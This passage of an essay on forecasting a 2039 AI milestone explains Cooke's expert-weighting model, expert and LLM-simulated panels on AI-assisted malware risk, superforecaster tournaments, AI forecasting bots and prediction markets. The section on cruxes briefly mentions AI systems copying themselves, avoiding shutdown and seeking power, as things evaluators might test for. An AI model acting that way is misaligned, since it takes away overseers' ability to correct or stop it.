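None of these procedures requires the organisers to check how well the experts estimate. Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, centres on that check. The experts agree beforehand on a formula for combining their answers, so they never have to agree on the answers themselves. The formula gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the experts don't know, but the analyst knows or will soon learn.

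For every question, each expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's percentiles are right, the true answer has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Over ten seed questions, the expected counts in those bins are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

The calibration score measures how far the actual counts are from these. Let M be the number of seed questions, s the share of true answers that landed in a bin, and p the share that should have. Then add up over the four bins:

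D = 2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. If the seed answers are independent, D for a perfectly calibrated expert approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value from this distribution, which is approximately the probability that such an expert would get a D at least this large by chance.

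Suppose Anna's ten answers fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the bins. Then

D = 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89

and her score is 0.83. This is the highest score anyone can get with ten seeds, because half an answer can't land in a bin. Ben's answers fall 4, 2, 1, 3. Seven of the ten lie outside his 90% ranges, where only one should. His D is 21.1 and his score is about 0.0001.

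An expert could score well on calibration with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an information score. It compares each expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole range of possible answers. (For most questions, that range runs from the panel's lowest to its highest value, plus a margin of 10% at each end.) If r is the share of the range that a bin takes up, the information score is

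I = Σ p ln(p/r)

When the quantity is a percentage, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 divides the range into bins of 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, and scores 0.55. An expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.2. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The table adds a third expert, Carla, and uses a cut-off of 0.05.

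| Expert | Answers per bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 49% |
| Ben | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.2 | 0.0001 | 0% |
| Carla | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 51% |

Ben would have had almost no weight even without the cut-off. Calibration scores within one panel often differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor, so confidence can't make up for poor calibration. The panel's result is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. In practice, the analyst chooses the cut-off by trying each possible value and keeping the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seeds.

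Carla's score shows how coarse the test is. Hanea and Nane construct a pair of experts with the same bin counts as Anna and Carla. The two give the same 5th and 95th percentiles for every question and differ only in four medians, which the second expert gets exactly right. She scores lower because the formula puts an exact hit in the lower of the two middle bins. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to treat any score above about 0.05 as good and not to read much into differences above that. This is sensible, but the weights still depend on those differences, so Carla would get less than half of Anna's weight if their information scores were equal.

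### How well the weights work

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, with 516 experts on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, had a calibration score above 0.05, but most panels had one or two of them.

With only ten questions, these differences could be luck. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. If no member is reliably better than the others, the real panel should score about the same as the shuffled ones. But if one member is good and the rest are poor, shuffling spreads the good answers around, which leaves every member a poor estimator and lowers the panel's average score. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, while luck would produce only two or three such cases.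 So some experts are better estimators than others, at least on the kinds of questions in those studies.

Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows, doesn't necessarily improve the forecast. Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the seed questions, but the analyst chose the weights to fit those questions. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights without it and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng then applied the same test to larger sets of studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies and no significant difference in a set of 40.

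Cooke replied that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. Both experts fit the record equally well, so a simple rule that weights them by fit gives them equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast becomes 68% heads, which leaves only 32% for the tail that was removed. Removing a head has the reverse effect. The test always shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the missing answer. The example is contrived, since it needs two experts who are equally wrong in opposite directions, but the bias is real and is worst when there are few seed questions.

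In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. On an index that multiplies calibration by information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two were equally good. By 2019, Cooke and colleagues had raised the count to 42 of 49 studies.

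The index obscures a trade-off between calibration and narrowness. On new questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, so the weighted panels were slightly less accurate about their own uncertainty. They scored higher on the index because their distributions were much narrower, with about twice the information score in the 33 studies. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false precision about 2039 could choose equal weights based on the same data. The index also uses the two scores that the weights are built to maximise, and Cooke, who invented the method, co-wrote both validations.

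There is some evidence that weighting the experts also makes the panel's median more accurate, though the method doesn't aim to do this. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 62 earlier studies in which the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74% of 75 million test predictions. Those predictions come from splitting the same studies in every possible way, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but the direction of the result is encouraging.

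The weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, the weights of seven experts ranged from 0 to 1, depending on which 13 seeds the analysts used. When one expert gets all the weight, the other experts' answers have no effect on the panel's answer. Hemming and colleagues, who added performance weights to an IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef, concluded that the weights can improve a panel's judgements but that nobody can guarantee this beforehand. They thought the main benefit was evidence that the chosen way of combining the answers deserves trust, even if it is a plain average.

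### Seed questions for a milestone without precedent

To apply the classical model to the 2039 question, an analyst would need at least ten seed questions that test the right kind of judgement. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by whether they concern the same subject as the real question and whether their answers are still in the future. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| | Answer not yet out | Answer exists but experts don't know it |
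|---|---|---|
| **Same subject** | Most desirable: what share of a set of real accounting jobs will the best AI system complete, in results due next month? | Reasonable: what share did it complete in a company's unpublished test? |
| **Neighbouring subject** | Reasonable: what share of US firms will report using AI in the next official survey? | Last resort: how many bank clerks did a given country employ ten years after cash machines arrived? |

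Seed questions can sometimes be found even for something unprecedented. When a parasite turned up in an oyster species in which nobody had studied it, analysts asked the experts about the same parasite in another oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. The nearest equivalent for the 2039 system would be questions about AI in single occupations, such as translation. But each oyster seed differed from the real question only in the oyster or the parasite. An AI system that beats most translators differs in both range of skills and cost from one that beats professionals in every office job, and the two are separated by thirteen years in which research could speed up or stall. An expert may also be excellent at predicting next month's test results because they know the companies' release schedules, but that knowledge is little help in forecasting 2039.

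Seeds should also have the same form as the real question, because good performance on one kind of task may not carry over to another. The classical model works with quantities, whereas the 2039 question has a yes-or-no answer. A version for yes-or-no questions exists, but it needs many more seeds and analysts have rarely used it. The analyst could instead ask what year the system will arrive. The seeds would then be about when smaller milestones will arrive, but the study could quickly score only those that arrive soon, which would favour experts who always expect fast progress.

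The calibration score assumes that the seed answers are independent, but the results of AI tests tend to rise together, because one strong new model can raise the best score on all of them in the same week. In the extreme case, ten seeds move in perfect step, and all ten answers land in the same bin for a perfectly calibrated expert. If that is a middle bin, D is 20 × ln(1/0.45) = 16, and the calibration score is 0.001. If it is an outer bin, the score is far lower. This expert therefore fails the 0.05 threshold every time. Real tests are less closely linked, but ten of them would still be closer to a test of one guess about the pace of AI than of ten. Mixing in questions about prices, chip supply and adoption by firms would help.

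Dividing the milestone into parts makes it easier to find seed questions for some of the parts. Suppose the probability that an AI system will have the required abilities by 2039 is 0.3, the probability that it will then cost no more than five times human labour is 0.8, and the probability that a company will then sell it is 0.85. The product is about 0.2. An analyst could write good seed questions about the cost of running AI models, since prices change often and anyone can look them up. But most of the uncertainty is about whether a system will have the required abilities, and that part has the worst seed questions.

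### Two expert panels on AI risk

Researchers have begun to use these protocols on AI, mostly to estimate harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an IDEA workshop that Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They imagined a criminal group that tricks its way into a large American company's computer systems, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the probability that the group would succeed at one step, making and deploying the malware, with help from a language model of a certain ability.

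To describe that ability, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They picked five, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the criminals were to succeed if that was the hardest challenge the model could solve. They also gave the experts a starting point of 25%, which was professional forecasters' estimate of the chance of success without a language model.

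Seven of the twenty invited experts completed the whole two-hour workshop. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each challenge, including five for discussion. The researchers later excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the language models of the time, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges. Newer models have long surpassed those available then, so the 30–35% estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

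The range of 40–65% comes largely from a disagreement between the two groups. On the fourth challenge, the published final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other. Their average, 48%, matches neither group's view. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model with that skill would help them a lot. The second thought that hacking challenges are tidy puzzles and real malware projects are messy, so solving the challenges showed little about real-world use. As with any proxy question, the hard part was inferring the real-world outcome from the test score.

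Each group's agreement is hard to interpret. On the easiest challenge, one expert first answered 75%, saw that the two others in the group had answered 25% and 25.5%, and changed to 30%. The discussion may have corrected a misreading, or the expert may have given in to pressure to agree. Several participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new challenge, because the challenges came in order of difficulty. A longer workshop with the challenges in random order would have been better, but five experts with usable answers would still be a very small sample.

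A much larger Delphi study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. They considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, under current trends, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They still put five risks above 10% if companies and governments took practical precautions.

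"Catastrophic" here can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a single hurricane can cause), or severe damage to things like democracy or privacy. An expert who gives a risk a 10% probability may be thinking of any of these. The 18 figures also aren't enough to calculate the probability of at least one catastrophe, because that depends on how the risks are related. With a 10% chance for each risk, the probability would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if the same event would cause them all.

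A Delphi study doesn't test its panellists on seed questions. With 272 people, chance differences between individuals largely cancel out, but any shared bias remains, and the experts in Cooke's studies were usually overconfident. The study is good evidence that informed people are worried, and of what worries them, but its percentages are less reliable than its ranking of the risks.

### Language models as simulated experts

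Human panels take a lot of time, which limits how many quantities they can estimate. SaferAI's method for modelling risk divides a scenario into steps and estimates a quantity for each. The malware scenario has six: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts, the chances of success at three stages, and the damage per successful attack. Multiplying these gives the expected damage in a year. The workshop took two hours to estimate one of the six, and a full model of AI risk might need hundreds. A later SaferAI study of ransomware, which had ten quantities to estimate, therefore used panels simulated by language models alongside human ones.

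Lorenz and Fritz tested how well such simulated panels work. They gave one language model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had it answer separately in each. In the full version, the model also acted as the facilitator, summarised the arguments, and prompted each role to revise its estimate.

The researchers started with quantities they could check. For three sets of cybersecurity tests, they hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' rates. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the five roles, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the panels' advantage disappeared when the researchers concealed the names of the agents and tests, so the panels were using prior information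 about particular systems.

This is easier than forecasting a milestone, because the panel can usually place the hidden agent between others whose results it has seen. On one of the three tests, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had been shown. Forecasts about 2039 always have this difficulty, because they concern systems better than any that exist now.

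For quantities nobody can check, researchers compared the simulated panels with human ones. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from the same group's by 13 points. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels mostly agreed with the human experts on probabilities, but agreed less well on how many criminals there would be and how often they would attack. In a model that multiplies these quantities, overestimating both the number of criminals and the frequency of attacks by half makes the expected damage 2.25 times too high, even if the probabilities are accurate.

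The simulated panels did worst at long range. In a repeat of an elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, their medians for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. We don't know whether the human experts are right either, but an answer that depends so much on which company's model one uses is a bad sign for a thirteen-year forecast.

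A bigger weakness is that one model playing five roles does not provide five independent judgments. In the ransomware study, different roles played by the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and only 0.5 points apart after they received the summary. Averaging works when people's errors differ enough to partly cancel. If the errors of five panellists have a correlation of 0.3, the average has 44% of the error variance of a single answer. If the correlation is 0.9, it has 92%, and adding 500 more panellists would reduce it only to 90%. Agreement among simulated experts is therefore almost no evidence that they are right. The ranges they gave were also too narrow to serve as 90% ranges, since they contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

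An advantage of simulated panels over human ones is that researchers can rerun them. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels gave oddly low figures for the size of a ransom. Their written reasoning showed that most of the roles had multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays, when the question was about how much a paying victim pays. The researchers reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A human panel might have made the same mistake without anyone noticing, much as some of LEAP's respondents misread their question.

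Language models are also easier to test with seed questions. Human experts get tired after a few dozen questions, while a model could answer thousands about events after its training data ends, which would measure its calibration far more precisely than ten seeds can. Those questions would still have to be about the near future. A language model has probably read the published surveys and the arguments around them, so its answer to the 2039 question may largely repeat what human experts have already said. An analyst who averaged it with their answers could count the same opinions twice.

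## Forecasters with a track record

Cooke's method needs seed questions because nobody has tested most experts' probabilities. Some forecasters have already been tested in public tournaments, where they predicted elections, wars and price changes and finished near the top. The case for asking them about AI is that accuracy is a skill, tournaments can measure it, and a person who has it can learn enough about AI to use it there.

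Most superforecasters qualified in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. A forecaster earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). A smaller number earned it later on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator recruits the site's best users.

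A single good year can be luck. If 2,000 people guessed at random, 40 would finish in the top 2%, but they would do no better than the rest the next year. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters stayed ahead for several years. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the same research group found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

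These forecasters usually start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Suppose the question is whether a finance minister will leave office within a year. If 12 of the last 60 comparable ministers did, the base rate is 20%. The forecaster then adjusts for the particular case, perhaps raising the estimate to 25% after the minister quarrels publicly with the prime minister and lowering it to 22% when they make up. In a team, members share their findings and challenge one another's reasoning before each gives a number.

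Forecasters have a mathematical reason to keep most adjustments small. If a forecaster's credences are consistent and the current one is p, the squares of all later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up on average to p(1 − p). For a credence of 0.2 in the 2039 system, that is 0.16. A forecaster who moves by ten points every month adds 0.01 each time and reaches that total in 16 months, with more than a decade still to go. One large change after important news is fine, but repeated large swings usually mean that the forecaster is overreacting.

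The first step of the method is the hardest for the 2039 question because there is no equivalent of the sixty ministers. 2039 is also about sixteen times as far away as the 300 days in Mellers's comparison.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts questions whose answers lay even further in the future. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes four stages of deliberation. Participants forecast dozens of short-run events as well as threats to humanity up to 2100. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay them, so it tested bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

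The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

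The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters may reflect more than a difference in knowledge about AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which knowledge of AI can't explain. A general sense of how fragile the world is probably affected all three. Recruitment may have mattered too. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9%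 of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

The discussions were also less intense than their four-month length suggests. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting most of the question in the meantime. He said his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Better-organised discussions might have changed more minds.

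### Eight weeks of looking for a crux

The institute organised a better-structured debate in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

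They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate explains less of the worried group's change than it seems to, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

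The main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. To rate a possible crux, a participant needs three numbers: the probability that the event happens, their estimate of catastrophe if it does, and their estimate if it doesn't. For example, a worried participant at 25% might think an event is 20% likely. If it happens, they would drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they would rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is

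0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

which is where they started, as it has to be for someone with consistent credences. Rosenberg and colleagues use this example to show what it means for a question to be at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle that reveals whether AI causes a catastrophe. At least half of each group had a question that good.

However, the groups' best questions mostly differed. Those for worried participants were about how research on controlling AI systems would go, while those for sceptics were about whether lethal technologies would be developed or AI systems would actually seek power. One of the strongest questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage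 points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably can't find a question that would settle much of their disagreement, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less. I don't think that follows.

The project found no test that would settle disagreements about AI catastrophe by 2030, as a load test can for engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will hold.

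Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement was not just a misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The deeper differences were in outlook. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

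The groups hardly disagreed about capability. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. That milestone resembles the 2039 system much more than extinction does, so the dispute over catastrophe is a poor reason to expect experts and superforecasters to disagree about when the system will arrive. However, forecasters who agree on 90% by 2100 could still give very different probabilities for 2039.

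### LEAP and the 2039 question

LEAP, the panel with the wording error described earlier, forecasts nearer dates. Murphy and colleagues report that its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Forecasts did not differ systematically among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

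In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI and repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. On the answer scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade (like credit cards), level 8 is a technology of the century (like electricity), and level 9 is a technology of the millennium (like agriculture).

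| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Average expected importance of AI in 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |

The superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 of a level in nine months, about twice as much as the experts. One such rise could be a sensible response to news. But people with consistent credences can't expect to keep revising in the same direction, so another rise or two like this would suggest that the superforecasters update too slowly.

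A second result suggests that the panel may be too cautious. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. But this is only one measure of one kind of work, and the 2039 system has to do every office job.

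The 20% estimate for the 2039 question came from multiplying the experts' medians, 80% and 25%. The three imaginary experts below have the same two medians, but the median of their answers to the whole question is only 10%.

| Expert | Before 2100 | By 2039, if before 2100 | By 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **25%** | **10%** |

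The product of the medians is 20%, but the median of the products is 10%, because the person in the middle is different in each column. If B and C swapped their answers in the second column, B would be in the middle throughout and the two methods would agree. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two numbers before taking the median.

A similar estimate for superforecasters needs one more assumption, that their dates are spread out like the experts' but three years earlier, to match their median of 2047. They would then reach 25% in 2036 and about 32% by 2039, which gives 0.8 × 0.32, or roughly 0.25. The choice between experts and superforecasters therefore seems to make little difference here, much less than the choice of wording did in the AI Impacts surveys.

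Both figures are forecasts of the panel's verdict, which could come later than the system itself. If the system went on sale in 2038 and most panellists needed two years to be convinced, the event in the survey would happen in 2040. A forecaster who expected this delay would give a lower probability for 2039 than the one they assign to the system existing by then.

It is also unclear which definition respondents saw. The main text of the institute's summary gives a fuller version of the definition in the 2039 question, including the 90th-percentile professional and the cost limit. A footnote instead describes the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher standard of performance, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. The main text's definition looks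 more like survey wording. If respondents saw the footnote's definition, 0.20 is the answer to a somewhat different question.

### AI systems as forecasters

Superforecasters are expensive and few, and AI systems can now do much of the same work. The institute tests these systems on ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses only questions about the future so that no system could have seen the answers in its training data. The institute issues 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others from regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in Niger each month. Each forecast gets a Brier score once the answer is known.

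In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every AI system on the benchmark. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced that July that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Parity falls short of beating the superforecasters, but it came sooner than either group's date would suggest.

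Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, had objected to the comparison before the July announcement. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. Companies can also keep entering new systems. If each of 100 entries had an independent 2% chance of passing the human score by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would pass. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. A fair test would give people and AI systems the same new questions at the same time.

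In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
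| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between the teams is far too small to distinguish from chance, but that doesn't prove that they are equally good. People took the top four places on the individual leaderboard but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Choosing the right bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

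AI seems to have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and he estimates that AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

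That advantage is smaller for the 2039 question, because no document contains the answer and much of the work is judging how one uncertain outcome changes the probability of another. Inferring the milestone from METR's eight-hour mark, for example, requires this kind of conditional judgement. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved since but are still behind the best superforecasters, and the institute is developing a benchmark to measure the difference.

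## Markets and forecasting platforms

A prediction market is open to anyone, whereas organizers have to find, test and invite superforecasters. People join a market because they think they can make money. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If "yes" costs 20 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 30% likely expects to gain 10 cents per contract, and their buying pushes the price of "yes" up towards their estimate. Someone who thinks the event is 10% likely can buy "no" for 80 cents, which pushes the price of "yes" down. News can change a price within minutes, whereas survey answers stay the same until the next round.

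People therefore read a price of 20 cents as a probability of 20%. More exactly, if all traders bet to maximise the long-run growth of their wealth, the price is the average of their credences, weighted by each trader's wealth. Suppose the engineer who has seen an unreleased AI system gives the 2039 system a probability of 0.6, while nine other traders give it 0.2. If each of the ten has $1,000, the price settles at 24 cents. If the engineer has $9,000 instead, it settles at 40 cents. Reciprocal scoring would penalise the engineer for reporting 0.6, but in a market the engineer could profit by betting on that estimate, provided the law and the engineer's employer allow it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but should make prices more accurate.

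### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus users state probabilities instead of buying contracts, and they earn points under a scoring rule meant to reward honesty. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* points out that the platform is not a prediction market. Its headline figure, called the community prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The nth-oldest active forecast has a weight proportional to e^√n.

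Suppose five people forecast 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, from oldest to newest. The ordinary median is 20%, but the weighted median is 40% because the two newest forecasts have 57% of the weight. The weights become more lopsided as more people forecast. With 1,800 active forecasts, the newest 100 have about 70% of the weight. The median on a popular AGI question therefore mainly reflects recent forecasts, and it is less broadly based than the total number of forecasters makes it look.

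Users also can't give a forecast more weight when they are sure of it. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic's complaint that "you can't size your bets", so a guess counts as much as an expert's forecast. The engineer's 0.6 would be one forecast among many. On the other hand, users can't move the median just by being rich, and they don't have to tie up money until a question resolves.

### Money locked up until 2039

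Suppose a contract on the 2039 system trades at 10 cents for "yes", and the true chance is 3%. A trader who knows this can buy "no" for 90 cents and will get back 97 cents on average. But the wait is thirteen years, so the expected return is

(0.97 / 0.90)^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 0.6% a year

A safe bond that pays 4% a year would turn the same 90 cents into $1.50, so the trader would do better to buy the bond even though the market price is wrong. To match the bond, "no" would have to fall to 58 cents, which would put "yes" at 42 cents.

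The wait discourages buyers of "yes" as well. If everyone agrees that the 2039 system is 20% likely and can earn 4% a year elsewhere, nobody should pay more than 12 cents for "yes" or 48 cents for "no". If "yes" trades anywhere between 12 and 52 cents, a newcomer has no reason to buy either side, so the price could stay far from 20 cents for years.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, therefore treat prices as discounted probabilities:

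price = probability × value today of $1 paid at settlement

Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "no" cost about 96 cents, which implied a 4% chance of his return, though few traders can have thought it that likely. According to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), people bet about $3.3 million on the question, mostly on "no".

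To estimate the discount, Gebele and Matthes looked at contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week, excluding those that later reversed sharply. Traders seemed to want a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year for waiting. The longer a contract had left to run, the more its price understated the chance of the likely outcome, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of this pattern. If the middle estimate of 4.4% also applied over thirteen years, a contract certain to pay a dollar in 2039 would sell for 57 cents today.

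Interest on open positions can reduce the problem. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, with positions valued at the last traded price. Only people in the United States and its territories with an average balance of at least $250 are eligible. With this interest, the trader who buys "no" at 90 cents earns about 4.1% a year, slightly more than the bond pays. If everyone agrees that the probability is 20%, the range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct shrinks from 12–52 cents to about 19–25 cents.

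That is a large improvement, but it depends on what else people could do with their money. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* compares prediction markets with a broad stock portfolio, which returns about 7% a year on average. For someone who demands 7%, the range is still 13–48 cents, even with Kalshi's interest. People who expect AGI soon may also expect AI stocks to return much more. The interest rate, which was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced the scheme, can also change at any time.

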